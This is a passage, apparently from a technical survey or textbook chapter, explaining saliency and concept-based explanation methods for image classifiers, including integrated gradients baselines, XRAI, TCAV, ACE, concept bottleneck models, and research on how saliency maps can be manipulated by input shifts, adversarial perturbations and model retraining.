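The factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for every pixel that equals the baseline, whatever its gradient. With a black baseline, black pixels therefore get no credit, just as when a gradient map is multiplied by the image. In *XRAI* (2019), Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues show a photograph of a black beetle for which the map highlights the bright background and leaves the middle of the beetle blank. Sturmfels and colleagues found the same problem with the black parts of a killer whale, and showed that a baseline of any other single color gives no credit to pixels of that color.

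A one-pixel model illustrates the problem. Its input $x$ runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and its score is $1 - x$, so darker pixels score higher. A black pixel scores 1, but its attribution is 0 with a black baseline and $(0 - 1) \times (-1) = 1$ with a white one.

Changing only the baseline can also shift credit from one feature to another. In the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$, $x_1$ got all the credit when the baseline was $(0, 0)$. If the baseline is $(1, 0)$, $x_2$ gets all the credit, because only $x_2$ changes along the line.

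Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that the model scores near zero and that carries no signal. They note that a low score is not enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is zero. If that picture were the baseline, traces of the microscope would appear in the map. For object recognition, they consider a black image a natural choice and also accept one made of noise. But zero, the value of a black pixel, is not neutral for every kind of data. Sturmfels and colleagues give the example of a medical model in which zero stands for a missing blood sugar value. A patient whose blood sugar really was zero would be dying, but the method would assign that reading no importance because it matches the baseline.

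Whether integrated gradients passes the input-shift test of Kindermans and colleagues also depends on the baseline.

### Blurred, random and averaged baselines

Sturmfels and colleagues compared several replacements for the black image. The most distant image moves each pixel as far as possible from its actual value, so no pixel matches the baseline and loses credit, but it contains a lot of information about the original and so does not represent absence. A blurred copy looks more like missing information to a person, but blurring hardly changes a pixel that resembles its neighbors, so this baseline favors edges and fine texture. Random noise favors no particular color, but some pixels in the image will match it by chance and lose their credit.

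Averaging the maps from many baselines removes these accidents. Expected gradients draws its baselines at random, often from the training images, so a missing pixel is treated as one that could have had any typical value. It needs more samples than integrated gradients with a single baseline before the total converges. If the baselines are noisy copies of the image, expected gradients closely resembles SmoothGrad multiplied by the input, but it multiplies each gradient by the noise alone and takes the gradients at random points between each noisy copy and the image.

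Sturmfels and colleagues used each baseline to rank the pixels of 1,000 correctly classified images, then replaced the highest-ranked pixels and measured how far the logit fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most of the other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the researchers replaced pixels by blurring them, which suggests that the test favors a baseline that represents missing pixels the same way the test does. The researchers did not name a best baseline.

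In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) measured how well integrated gradients maps matched the regions people had marked in the images, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 is chance.

| Images | Black | Black and white, averaged | Two random, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 0.655 | 0.667 | 0.689 |
| Open Images photographs | 0.557 | 0.572 | 0.600 |
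| Retinal scans | 0.833 | 0.824 | 0.791 |

The baselines rank in one order on the scans and in the reverse order on both sets of photographs, so a baseline that works well on one kind of image may be the wrong choice for another. Agreement with human markings is also evidence that an explanation is plausible rather than that it is faithful to the model.

The choice of baseline can determine which method appears better. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports scores on 500 ImageNet images from a test that inserts and deletes pixels, where higher is better. Guided integrated gradients scored 0.254 with a black baseline, compared with 0.156 for the plain method, but the plain method scored higher with a blurred baseline, at 0.304 to 0.288.

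*FRInGe* (2026) warns that the baseline is "not a benign implementation detail". But habits have changed little. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) still describe a black image as standard practice and use it with 200 steps.

### XRAI and guided integrated gradients

Two later methods from Google try to make the maps less grainy. XRAI scores regions instead of single pixels. Its developers had tested integrated gradients on artificial functions of two pixels. Each function equals 1 when both pixels are 127 and takes random values of at most 0.5 at the other points of a coarse grid. Both pixels matter equally at the peak, because changing either one lowers the score. Yet for some of these functions integrated gradients gave one pixel an attribution of zero, since the result depends on the function's values between the baseline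 and the peak. Completeness still fixed the sum of the two attributions, which suggested that totals over a region would be more reliable than scores for single pixels.

XRAI therefore computes integrated gradients from both a black and a white baseline. A pixel close to one baseline is far from the other, and its two distances always add up to the same number. XRAI also cuts the image into overlapping segments at six scales, then repeatedly picks the segment with the most attribution per unit of area. In experiments by Kapishnikov and colleagues, XRAI's maps matched the outlines of objects with a score of 0.836, against 0.742 for Grad-CAM and 0.729 for integrated gradients with the same two baselines. The researchers also started from a blurred image, sharpened the highest-ranked parts first and recorded how quickly the class score recovered. On this measure XRAI scored slightly higher than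 Grad-CAM on one network (0.720 to 0.703) and slightly lower on another (0.749 to 0.760).

Guided integrated gradients changes the path. At each step, it moves only the 10% of pixels with the smallest derivatives among those that have not yet reached their final values. This is meant to avoid steep regions where irrelevant pixels receive attribution. Completeness and Implementation Invariance still hold, but Linearity is no longer guaranteed, because the path depends on the model and the sum of two models has its own path.

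With a black baseline, the guided method raised the match with human markings from 0.655 to 0.712 on ImageNet but lowered it from 0.833 to 0.619 on the retinal scans. Forcing the path back to the straight line at 20 points raised the score for the scans to 0.863. Myana and colleagues, who propose a competing method, object that avoiding steep regions discards real signal along with noise. In their comparison on six networks, the guided method did worse than plain integrated gradients on all six when they deleted the highest-ranked pixels, and better on only two when they inserted those pixels.

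### What the axioms leave unproved

Integrated gradients can introduce artifacts of its own, because the straight-line path and the baseline are both choices of the method. The examples above show that each can move credit from one feature to another while completeness holds. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore went too far in concluding that the axiomatic approach rules out such artifacts, so that any oddity in a map must come from the data or the network. The axioms guarantee that the attributions follow consistently from a definition of importance, but not that this definition matches what the network relied on in a particular photograph.

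Another weakness, which Sturmfels and colleagues note, is that the images along the line do not come from the training distribution. Sundararajan and colleagues raised the same objection to pixel-removal tests. Since most of the credit accumulates near the baseline, a map made with a black baseline may largely reflect how the network responds to very dark pictures.

None of the axioms requires similar images to have similar maps. Lundstrom and colleagues proved that in networks with ReLUs there may be no limit on how fast the attributions change as the image changes. Myana and colleagues report that changes to an image too small to see can alter the maps drastically without changing the prediction.

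Sarpong and Commey cite a theorem that no attribution method can satisfy even a small set of reasonable requirements at once, so adding axioms will not remove every such problem. They conclude that choosing a method means choosing which axioms to keep, and that researchers should publish a heatmap together with the assumptions behind it. For integrated gradients, those assumptions include the baseline, the path and the output the map explains.

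## Concept activation vectors and the TCAV score

Gradient maps, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all score the pixels of one image. Kim and colleagues saw two limits in this. To learn how a network recognizes cats in general, a user has to look through many maps and summarize them by eye. The user also can't choose which concept to test. If the ears are brighter in one cat's map than in another's, the two maps don't show how much ears matter to the class "cat".

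Their alternative, posted in 2017 and presented at a machine learning conference in 2018, is testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). The user picks a concept, such as stripes, and a class, such as "zebra", and gets one number measuring how consistently the concept raises the network's score for that class. The user defines the concept with example pictures, so it doesn't have to be one of the network's labels, and the network doesn't have to be retrained.

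In the Grad-CAM study of doctors and nurses, the researchers had to infer from the maps that gender was the problem, but with TCAV they could have tested for it directly. Google's *At I/O '19* (2019), which announced that the code was open source, used almost the same example, a model that treats being male as an important characteristic of a doctor.

### From example pictures to a score

The procedure has six steps:

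1. Collect pictures that show the concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations of one chosen layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the activations of the concept pictures from those of the random ones.
4. Take the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing toward the concept pictures, and scale it to length 1. This is the concept activation vector (CAV).
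5. For each image of the class, compute how fast the class's logit rises as the activations move along the CAV.
6. Count the share of images for which it rises. This is the TCAV score.

The activations of a convolutional layer form one long list, so a layer with 512 feature maps of 14 by 14 yields 100,352 numbers per image. With this many dimensions and only a few hundred pictures, a linear classifier can almost always separate the two sets perfectly, even if the "concept" pictures have nothing in common. Its accuracy is therefore informative only on pictures it was not trained on. The original software uses a linear support vector machine by default, according to *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025). Some later methods skip the classifier and subtract the mean activations of the random pictures from those of the concept pictures.

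For step 5, let $a$ be the layer's activations for image $x$, $v$ the CAV, and $h_c$ the rest of the network, which turns the activations into the logit of class $c$. The sensitivity of the class to the concept at this image is the directional derivative

$$s_c(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_c(a + \epsilon v) - h_c(a)}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_c(a) \cdot v$$

Where a gradient map has a derivative for every pixel, TCAV has one per image, and it belongs to the concept. If $X_c$ is the set of images of class $c$, the score is

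$$\text{TCAV}_c = \frac{|\{x \in X_c : s_c(x) > 0\}|}{|X_c|}$$

Take a layer with only two units, the CAV $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and five zebra images:

| Image | Gradient of the zebra logit | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 |
| 2 | (2, −1) | 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2 |
| 4 | (1, −1) | 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 |
| 5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 |

Four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8.

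A score near 1 means moving toward the concept raises the logit for almost every image of the class, and a score near 0.5 means it has no consistent effect. A score near 0 usually means the concept lowers the logit. But only positive sensitivities count toward the score, so a concept with no effect on the logit would also score 0.

The score uses only the signs of the sensitivities. If the gradient for the fourth image were (100, −100) instead of (1, −1), its sensitivity would be −20 and the average over the five images would fall from 0.5 to −3.46, but the score would still be 0.8. Two concepts with a score of 0.9 may therefore differ greatly in their effect on the logit. Kim and colleagues note that a measure could include magnitude, but they preferred the count because it is easy to interpret for a whole class.

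Like a gradient map, the TCAV score reflects only the effect of very small changes, not how much the stripes already in the picture contributed. If the stripes have saturated the logit, the sign of the sensitivity may depend on small details of the CAV.

### Encoded and used

As Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) explain in *α-TCAV*, the classifier's accuracy on new pictures indicates whether the layer encodes the concept, while the sensitivities indicate whether the network uses the concept for the class in question.

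A network can encode a concept without using it. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (Labroo, Qian and Knill, 2026) applies the method to software that grades spoken English tests, whose results can affect immigration and employment. A fair grade should not depend on the speaker's age or first language. Labroo and colleagues found that how easily a linear classifier could recover such an attribute from the activations did not reliably indicate how much it influenced the grade. They suspect bias only if an irrelevant attribute is recoverable and its direction lines up with the direction that raises the grade.

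### The significance test

Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a CAV, and that CAV may score high by luck. In the two-unit example, the arbitrary direction (1, 0) gives sensitivities of 1, 2, −1, 1 and 0.5, so it also scores 0.8. The opposite direction, (−1, 0), scores 0.2. Directions unrelated to the concept are as likely to point one way as the other, so their scores average 0.5 over many attempts.

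Kim and colleagues train a CAV for each concept repeatedly, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random pictures each time. A meaningful concept should give similar scores from run to run. A two-sided t-test then checks whether the average score differs from 0.5 by more than the variation between runs would explain. To reduce false alarms further, they apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of hypotheses, here two. They discard CAVs that don't reach $p < 0.025$.

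In one layer of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network from Google, the concept "dotted" had a misleadingly high score for the zebra class, but the test rejected the CAVs in that layer. Wherever the CAVs passed, "striped" was the most important texture.

A score can be statistically significant and still be close to 0.5. If 500 scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, an average of 0.525 differs significantly from 0.5, although the concept raises the logit for barely more than half of the images. All the runs also share the same concept pictures, so the test cannot detect a fault in those pictures. A significant score can also be unstable, since Wenkmann and Garreau found that scores can keep varying between runs no matter how many random pictures each run uses.

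Users may also run far fewer repetitions than the original study. The short example in the instructions for Kim and colleagues' code sets the number of random experiments to 2. Interpreting a TCAV score therefore requires knowing how many runs it averages and whether it passed the test.

### Relative concept vectors

Related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have CAVs that point in similar directions, so a high score for one may come partly from what it shares with the other. To tell them apart, Kim and colleagues compute a relative CAV by training the linear classifier to separate one concept from the other instead of from random pictures. To compare striped, dotted and meshed textures, for example, they use the dotted and meshed pictures together as the negative examples for "striped".

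The score from a relative CAV depends on which concepts are compared, so a low score doesn't mean that the concept lowers the class's logit. Suppose that moving toward stripes raises the zebra logit at a rate of 3 and moving toward dots raises it at a rate of 2. If the CAVs are simple differences between means, the direction from dots to stripes has a sensitivity of 3 − 2 = 1, and the reverse direction has a sensitivity of −1. If these signs hold for every zebra image, "dotted" gets a relative score of 0 even though moving toward dots raises the logit.

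Many of the original results use relative CAVs. For instance, the finding that stripes matter most for zebras means that they matter more than the other textures in the comparison.

### Findings on GoogLeNet and Inception v3

Kim and colleagues computed scores for all the layers they studied in GoogLeNet and for the last three in Inception v3. Some results matched common sense. Red was important for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds.

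Earlier researchers had generated a picture that strongly activated a network's dumbbell unit, and it showed a dumbbell with an arm attached. That single picture suggested that a network could associate arms with dumbbells. Thirty pictures of each concept, collected from an image search engine, were enough for TCAV to measure this association, and "arms" scored as more important to the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts.

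Other results pointed to social bias. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and ping-pong balls were associated with a particular race, as an earlier study had suggested. Neither network had gender or race among its training labels. These scores show that activations typical of a group of people push a logit upward, but they don't show how often this causes the network to make mistakes. Measuring that would require comparing error rates on pictures of different groups.

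The scores also varied by layer. Race influenced the ping-pong class more strongly in layers closer to the output, while texture affected the zebra class in earlier layers. Similarly, the linear classifiers recognized objects and people more accurately in later layers, though they could recognize colors from the activations of any layer.

Researchers can also use a CAV to sort pictures by how closely their activations align with it, which sometimes shows what the example pictures had in common. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes with a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, perhaps because the executives in the examples wore suits and ties.

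In a small additional experiment, Kim and colleagues altered two images so that Inception v3 classified them as zebras with at least 99% confidence. One was essentially random noise, and the other was a picture of something else with changes too small to see. The scores for "striped" were distributed differently for these images than for real zebras. The researchers suggest that unusual scores might serve as a warning of such attacks, but they do not claim to have built a defense.

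Most of these findings match what people already believed about the networks, which makes them plausible but doesn't prove them faithful. Kim and colleagues got stronger evidence from an experiment with captioned pictures, where they could estimate the right answer independently.

### The diabetic retinopathy model

Kim and colleagues also worked with a doctor to examine a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, a treatable eye disease that can cause blindness. It assigns each photograph of the retina a level from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe). Doctors base the grade on specific signs, such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) or scars from laser treatment.

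For level 4, the signs that doctors associate with that level had high TCAV scores and an irrelevant sign had a low one. For level 1, microaneurysms, which are a sign of that level, scored high. But a second type of aneurysm, which is more common at level 2, also scored fairly high, and the model often graded level 1 cases as level 2. After seeing the scores, the doctor said she would like the model to give this second sign less weight at level 1.

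TCAV linked the model's output to a named medical sign, which no saliency map would have done, so the doctor could discuss the model in her own terms. However, the result does not fully explain the error. The score shows that the second sign tends to raise the logit for level 1. The model predicts level 2 when the level 2 logit is higher, so the sign explains the mistake only if it raises that logit more. The level 1 score cannot show this, because it measures only how often the sign raises the level 1 logit. A direct test would have been to reduce the sign's influence and measure whether the errors became rarer.

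### Finding concepts automatically

TCAV can only test concepts that someone has thought of. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) tried to remove this limit with ACE, a method that finds concepts automatically. They applied it to Inception v3 and 100 ImageNet classes.

ACE takes 50 images of a class and segments each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture textures, parts and whole objects. It enlarges every segment to the network's input size, records the activations of a late layer and groups segments with similar activations into 25 clusters. It then removes outliers and clusters that come from only a few images, treats each remaining cluster as a concept and ranks the concepts by TCAV score.

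Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether the clusters made sense to people by showing 30 participants sets of six segments and asking which one did not belong. The participants were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for hand-labeled concepts. In another test, participants described each cluster in one word, and on average 56% chose the most common word or a synonym. The clusters are therefore coherent, but people may name them differently.

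ACE ranked the players' jerseys above the ball for the class "basketball", an association that few users would have thought to test. The researchers inspected 50 training images of the class and found a jersey in 48.

They also pasted segments from a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network correctly classified more than 80% of these collages. The concepts can thus be enough for a correct classification without the object's overall shape. This is better evidence than a high TCAV score alone because the test measures the network's answers, though a collage is an unusual input.

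ACE sometimes returns meaningless clusters or duplicates. For example, it found separate concepts for wavy, calm and shiny ocean, all with similarly high scores. It also misses concepts that are not patches of pixels, such as abstract relations between objects. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, add that generic segments can mix several features into one concept. Their method instead generates a list of attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak", uses a second model to find and outline them in the images, and builds the CAVs from the outlined regions. This gives each concept a name, but the names and outlines depend on models other than the one being examined.

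### Building concepts into the network

A developer who knows in advance which concepts matter can train the network to use them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, a study whose authors also include Been Kim, resized one layer so that it had exactly one unit per concept. The first part of the network, $g$, predicts the concepts from the image, and the second part, $f$, predicts the answer from the concepts alone. In the joint version, training minimizes

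$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)),\, y\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x),\, c_j\big)$$

where $y$ is the correct answer, $c_j$ the correct value of concept $j$, and each $L$ a measure of error. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count compared with the answer. In the independent version, the two parts train separately, and $f$ learns from the correct concept values.

Koh and colleagues tested the design on grading arthritis in knee x-rays on a four-level scale, using ten concepts such as bone spurs, and on identifying 200 bird species in photographs, using 112 concepts such as wing color. For comparison, they trained standard networks and tested how well linear classifiers fitted to the networks' activations, as in TCAV, could recover the concepts. The table gives root mean square errors for the x-rays and the share of wrong answers for the birds, so lower numbers are better throughout.

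| Network | X-ray grade | X-ray concepts | Bird species | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |

The bottleneck didn't reduce accuracy on the x-rays but reduced it somewhat on the birds. The concept errors also matter for TCAV, because a CAV is of little use if the classifier behind it can't recognize the concept. Koh and colleagues also object to explaining an already trained network this way because, even if a direction predicts a concept well, nobody knows how to change the network's activations to alter only its estimate of that concept.

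In a bottleneck model, a user can overwrite the model's value for a concept. A radiologist who sees that what the model took for a bone spur is an artifact can set that concept to zero and see the new grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by substituting the recorded concept values. Correcting two concepts reduced the error in the x-ray grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

Koh and colleagues also tested whether the bottleneck protects against misleading backgrounds. They pasted images of each bird species onto one type of background for training and switched the backgrounds for testing. The standard network misclassified 62.7% of the test birds, compared with 48.2% for the joint bottleneck. Different species share concepts such as wing color, so each concept appeared against many backgrounds during training. They do not expect every set of concepts to help in this way.

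The main drawback is that someone has to label the concepts in the training data. A unit named after a concept also may not represent it. When Koh and colleagues set $\lambda$ too low in the x-ray model, the units matched their concepts less closely, and replacing their values with the correct ones made the predicted grades slightly worse.

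## Testing whether a map changes when the model's behavior does not

Nobody knows the correct saliency map for a photograph, but in some cases two maps should clearly be the same. If transforming the input does not affect the model, the explanation should not change either. Kindermans and colleagues call this requirement input invariance. They tested it by adding a constant to every pixel value, a routine step in preparing data.

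### A shift that the network cancels

Some programs store black as 0 and white as 1, while others store black as −1 and white as 0. Converting from the first encoding to the second subtracts 1 from every pixel value. A network trained on the first encoding would misread the converted images, but correcting the biases in its first layer fixes this. Let $w$ be the weights of a first-layer unit, $b$ its bias, and $m$ the list of constants added to every image. If the new bias is $b - w \cdot m$, the unit's sum stays the same:

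$$w \cdot (x + m) + (b - w \cdot m) = w \cdot x + b$$

Every later layer then receives the same numbers as before, so the two networks have identical outputs and gradients for corresponding images.

Take a single ReLU unit with weights $(2, -1)$, and subtract 1 from both inputs:

| | Original | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (0.5, 1) | (−0.5, 0) |
| Bias | 1 | 2 |
| Output | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
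| Gradient times input | (1, −1) | (−1, 0) |

The unit does exactly the same thing in both cases. But according to gradient times input, the first feature changes from raising the output to lowering it, and the second changes from lowering it to having no effect.

### Results on handwritten digits

Kindermans and colleagues trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, then built an equivalent network for the same digits with values from −1 to 0. Both networks were 98.3% accurate. In a second experiment, they shifted the pixel values by a checkered pattern, so different pixels changed by different amounts. A saliency method passes the test if it produces identical maps for the two networks.

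| Method | Uniform shift | Checkered shift |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map, guided backpropagation, PatternNet | Pass | Pass |
| Gradient times input | Fail | Fail |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | Fail | Fail |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | Pass | Fail |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Fail | Fail |
| PatternAttribution | Pass | Pass |

The methods in the first row never multiply by the pixel values, so adding a constant to them cannot affect the map. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which Kindermans and others had developed earlier, estimate from the training data which input patterns drive each unit. They use covariances, which do not change when the same constant is added to every image.

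The black baseline is an image filled with the lowest pixel value in the dataset. A uniform shift changes this value by the same amount as the pixels, so the difference between image and baseline stays the same. Under a checkered shift, the baseline is still a single color, and the checks appear in the map.

Kindermans and colleagues then designed a shift to produce a picture of their choice. If $\hat{s}$ is the desired map and $g$ the gradient at some image $x$, the shift

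$$m = \frac{\hat{s}}{g} - x$$

turns the input into $\hat{s}/g$, and multiplying by the gradient gives $\hat{s}$. In the one-unit example, a shift of $(-0.5, -6)$ with a new bias of −4 keeps the output at 1 and changes gradient times input to $(0, 5)$. All the credit now goes to the second feature, whose weight is negative.

For the MNIST network, the desired map was a hand-drawn cat. The researchers limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit remained visible. The cat appeared in the maps explaining the digit from gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients with either baseline, but not in those from PatternAttribution. A person would notice a cat on top of a digit, but Kindermans and colleagues point out that a similar distortion in a language or audio model might go unnoticed.

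Guided backpropagation passes even though it barely distinguishes a cat from a dog, so a pass is weak evidence in a method's favor.

### Whether the baseline is at fault

There is a good defense of integrated gradients against the zero-baseline result. Zero is black in the first encoding and white in the second, so the test compared a map made with a black baseline to one made with a white baseline.

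The one-unit example confirms this. With a baseline of $(0, 0)$, integrated gradients gives $(1, -1)$ for the original unit and $(-1, 0)$ for the shifted one. The attributions changed because the reference picture changed, since the original unit also gets $(-1, 0)$ with a white baseline, which is $(1, 1)$ in its encoding.

*Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) argues that Kindermans and colleagues' comparison was unfair because the black baseline moved with the data and the zero baseline did not. In its experiments, shifting the zero baseline by the same amount as the images made the two maps agree again.

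Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) had already stated the general principle, affine scale invariance, in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. Because integrated gradients has this property, it gives the same attributions in Fahrenheit and Celsius, provided the input, baseline and model are all converted together. The principle also covers the checkered shift if the checks are added to the baseline too.

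This defense works for the integrated gradients formula but not for gradient times input, which has no baseline to move. Even with integrated gradients, a user who sets the baseline to zero may not know what picture zero represents. If the software first subtracts the average color of the training images, for example, a zero baseline is a uniform picture of that color rather than a black one.

Kindermans and colleagues note that normalizing the data to cancel the shift would have let many of the failing methods pass. They don't consider this a general solution, because it wouldn't cancel other transformations. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on gradient-based methods, has since listed input invariance among the requirements for attribution maps. *FRInGe* defines the baseline by the model's predicted probabilities instead of by pixel values, so nobody has to choose a pixel value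 to represent missing information.

### Small changes to the image

In the shift test, the image stays the same and only its encoding changes. Other researchers altered the image itself, but too slightly for a person to notice. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for a change $\delta$ that would alter the map $I$ as much as possible without changing the predicted class:

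$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{with} \quad |\delta_i| \le \epsilon \text{ for every pixel value } i$$

Here $D$ measures the difference between two maps. One version of the attack lowered the scores of the pixels that had ranked highest, another moved the map's center of mass, and a third pushed importance toward a chosen region. In one photograph of a trailer truck, the highlights moved from the truck to a cloud above it, but the model still predicted "trailer truck".

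The researchers attacked gradient maps, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 ImageNet photographs. Integrated gradients was the hardest to change. Even without an attack, when every pixel value was randomly raised or lowered by 8, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000, on average, for all three methods. The overall shape of the maps survived this noise, so the ranking of individual pixels is much less reliable than the general region a map highlights.

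Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the fragility of saliency maps to the model's nonlinearity and the large number of pixels. When the image changes by a small amount $\delta$, the gradient map changes by approximately $H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of the score's second derivatives. In a linear model, $H$ is zero and the map is the same for every image.

The number of pixels matters because many tiny changes can add up. Suppose a unit has 150,528 weights of equal size whose squares sum to 1. Changing every pixel value by $\epsilon$, randomly up or down, typically moves the unit's sum by about $\epsilon$. If each change has the same sign as its weight, the sum moves by about $388\epsilon$. With a single unit, this would rescale the whole map without altering its pattern, but a deep network has many units, and an attack can change the pattern by affecting some more than others. On CIFAR-10,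 whose images are much smaller, the maps were harder to change, as expected.

Unlike the shift test, these attacks do not show that the method is wrong, a distinction Ghorbani and colleagues make themselves. The gradient maps correctly describe how the score responds to tiny changes in the original image and in the altered one, and they differ because the network's response differs. A doctor who chooses a biopsy site from such a map would still be misled, because the doctor assumes that the map applies to more than one exact arrangement of pixels.

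### Curvature and smoothing

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made maps match a target of their choice. Given an image $x$ and a target map $h^t$, they searched for a nearby image $x'$ that minimizes

$$\|h(x') - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|S(x') - S(x)\|^2$$

where $h$ is the explanation method, $S$ the network's output and $\gamma$ the weight on keeping that output the same. They could give a photograph of a dog the saliency map of a cat, and in another example the map became a written message that someone had manipulated the explanation. They tried 100 images for each of six methods, including integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and PatternAttribution. All the predicted classes stayed the same, and the outputs typically changed by about 0.001. PatternAttribution had survived every shift that Kindermans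 and colleagues tried, so input invariance offers no protection against this attack.

Dombrowski and colleagues explain the effect with geometry. Images with the same score for a class form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Moving along the surface leaves the score unchanged, but where the surface bends sharply, the gradient's direction changes quickly.

For example, a ReLU network can compute the score $S(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$ as $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. The inputs $(1, 0.99)$ and $(0.99, 1)$ both score 1, but the gradient is $(1, 0)$ at the first and $(0, 1)$ at the second. Changing each feature by 0.01 therefore moves all the importance from one to the other. The points that score 1 form a right angle, and the two inputs lie on either side of its corner.

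A smooth function can replace the sharp corner of the ReLU:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big)$$

When $\beta$ is large, this function is almost identical to the ReLU, and when $\beta$ is small, the corner is gently rounded. For a softplus network and gradients scaled to length 1, Dombrowski and colleagues proved that the maps at two images $p$ and $q$ with the same score satisfy

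$$\|h(p) - h(q)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p, q) \le \beta C\, d(p, q)$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the greatest curvature of the surface nearby, $d$ the distance along the surface and $C$ a constant that depends on the weights. Two images can differ very little in their pixels and still be far apart along a winding surface.

Their remedy is to keep the original network for predictions but compute the map with softplus units, with $\beta$ of about 1. In the example, the gradients become approximately $(0.502, 0.498)$ and $(0.498, 0.502)$, so the map barely changes between the two inputs. In their experiments, softplus smoothing largely recovered the original explanation from a manipulated image, and so did SmoothGrad as the noise level rose. For a network with a single unit, they proved that softplus smoothing is equivalent to SmoothGrad with unlimited samples and a particular noise distribution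 that closely resembles a bell curve. Softplus smoothing takes less computation than SmoothGrad because it computes only one gradient. An attacker who knows about either defense can target the smoothed map directly, but with much less success.

The drawback is an "explanation gap" like the one Mehrpanah and colleagues measured. In the example, the softplus version gives both inputs a score of 1.69 instead of 1 and divides the credit almost equally where the original score depends on only one feature.

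Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, also found that saliency maps scored better on infidelity when they replaced the network's ReLUs with softplus units and used a smoother form of pooling, the step that shrinks feature maps. Infidelity measures how poorly a map predicts the output's response to changes in the input. But the smoothing changed the network as well as the map, so part of the improvement comes from the network being easier to explain.

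### Altering the model

Someone who controls the model can change its maps for all images at once. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, continued training three ImageNet networks to classify correctly while producing misleading maps. In one experiment they aimed to make Grad-CAM highlight the edges of the picture, whatever the picture showed. On ResNet-50 this worked for 97.3% of 10,000 new images, by the researchers' own threshold, and accuracy fell only from 76.1% to 74.2%.

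They also tried to swap the maps for "African elephant" and "firetruck" in images that contained both. The swap often worked on VGG19 and ResNet-50 but almost never on DenseNet-121.

The network might have changed how it classified images along with its maps, in which case the new maps would be faithful. Heo and colleagues checked this on a DenseNet-121 that they had trained to lower the Grad-CAM scores of the pixels ranked highest in its original maps. They removed pixels in the order of the original map and recorded how quickly the classification score fell. It fell at almost the same rate in the original and altered networks. When they removed pixels in the order of the altered network's own map, the score fell more slowly than when they removed pixels at random. The altered network apparently still used the same parts of the image, although its new map highlighted other parts.

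Such changes could hide discrimination. Heo and colleagues trained a model to predict people's incomes, and its map showed race and sex as highly important. After further training, the model's accuracy was essentially the same, but its map no longer showed either as important. A regulator who received only the altered model would have no original map to compare with the new one.

Using more than one method may expose the manipulation. When the researchers made Grad-CAM highlight the edges on ResNet-50, gradient maps computed at a late layer did not move to the edges for any image. On DenseNet-121, however, they did so for 92.1% of images. SmoothGrad was harder to manipulate. Making it produce a convincing false map on VGG19 lowered the model's accuracy by about 10 percentage points, even when an answer counted as correct if the right class was among the top five.

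Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, explain why the maps can change so much while the predictions barely change. Natural images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. Training determines the model's outputs on that part, but not how the outputs change in directions that lead away from it. A gradient map also includes those directions.

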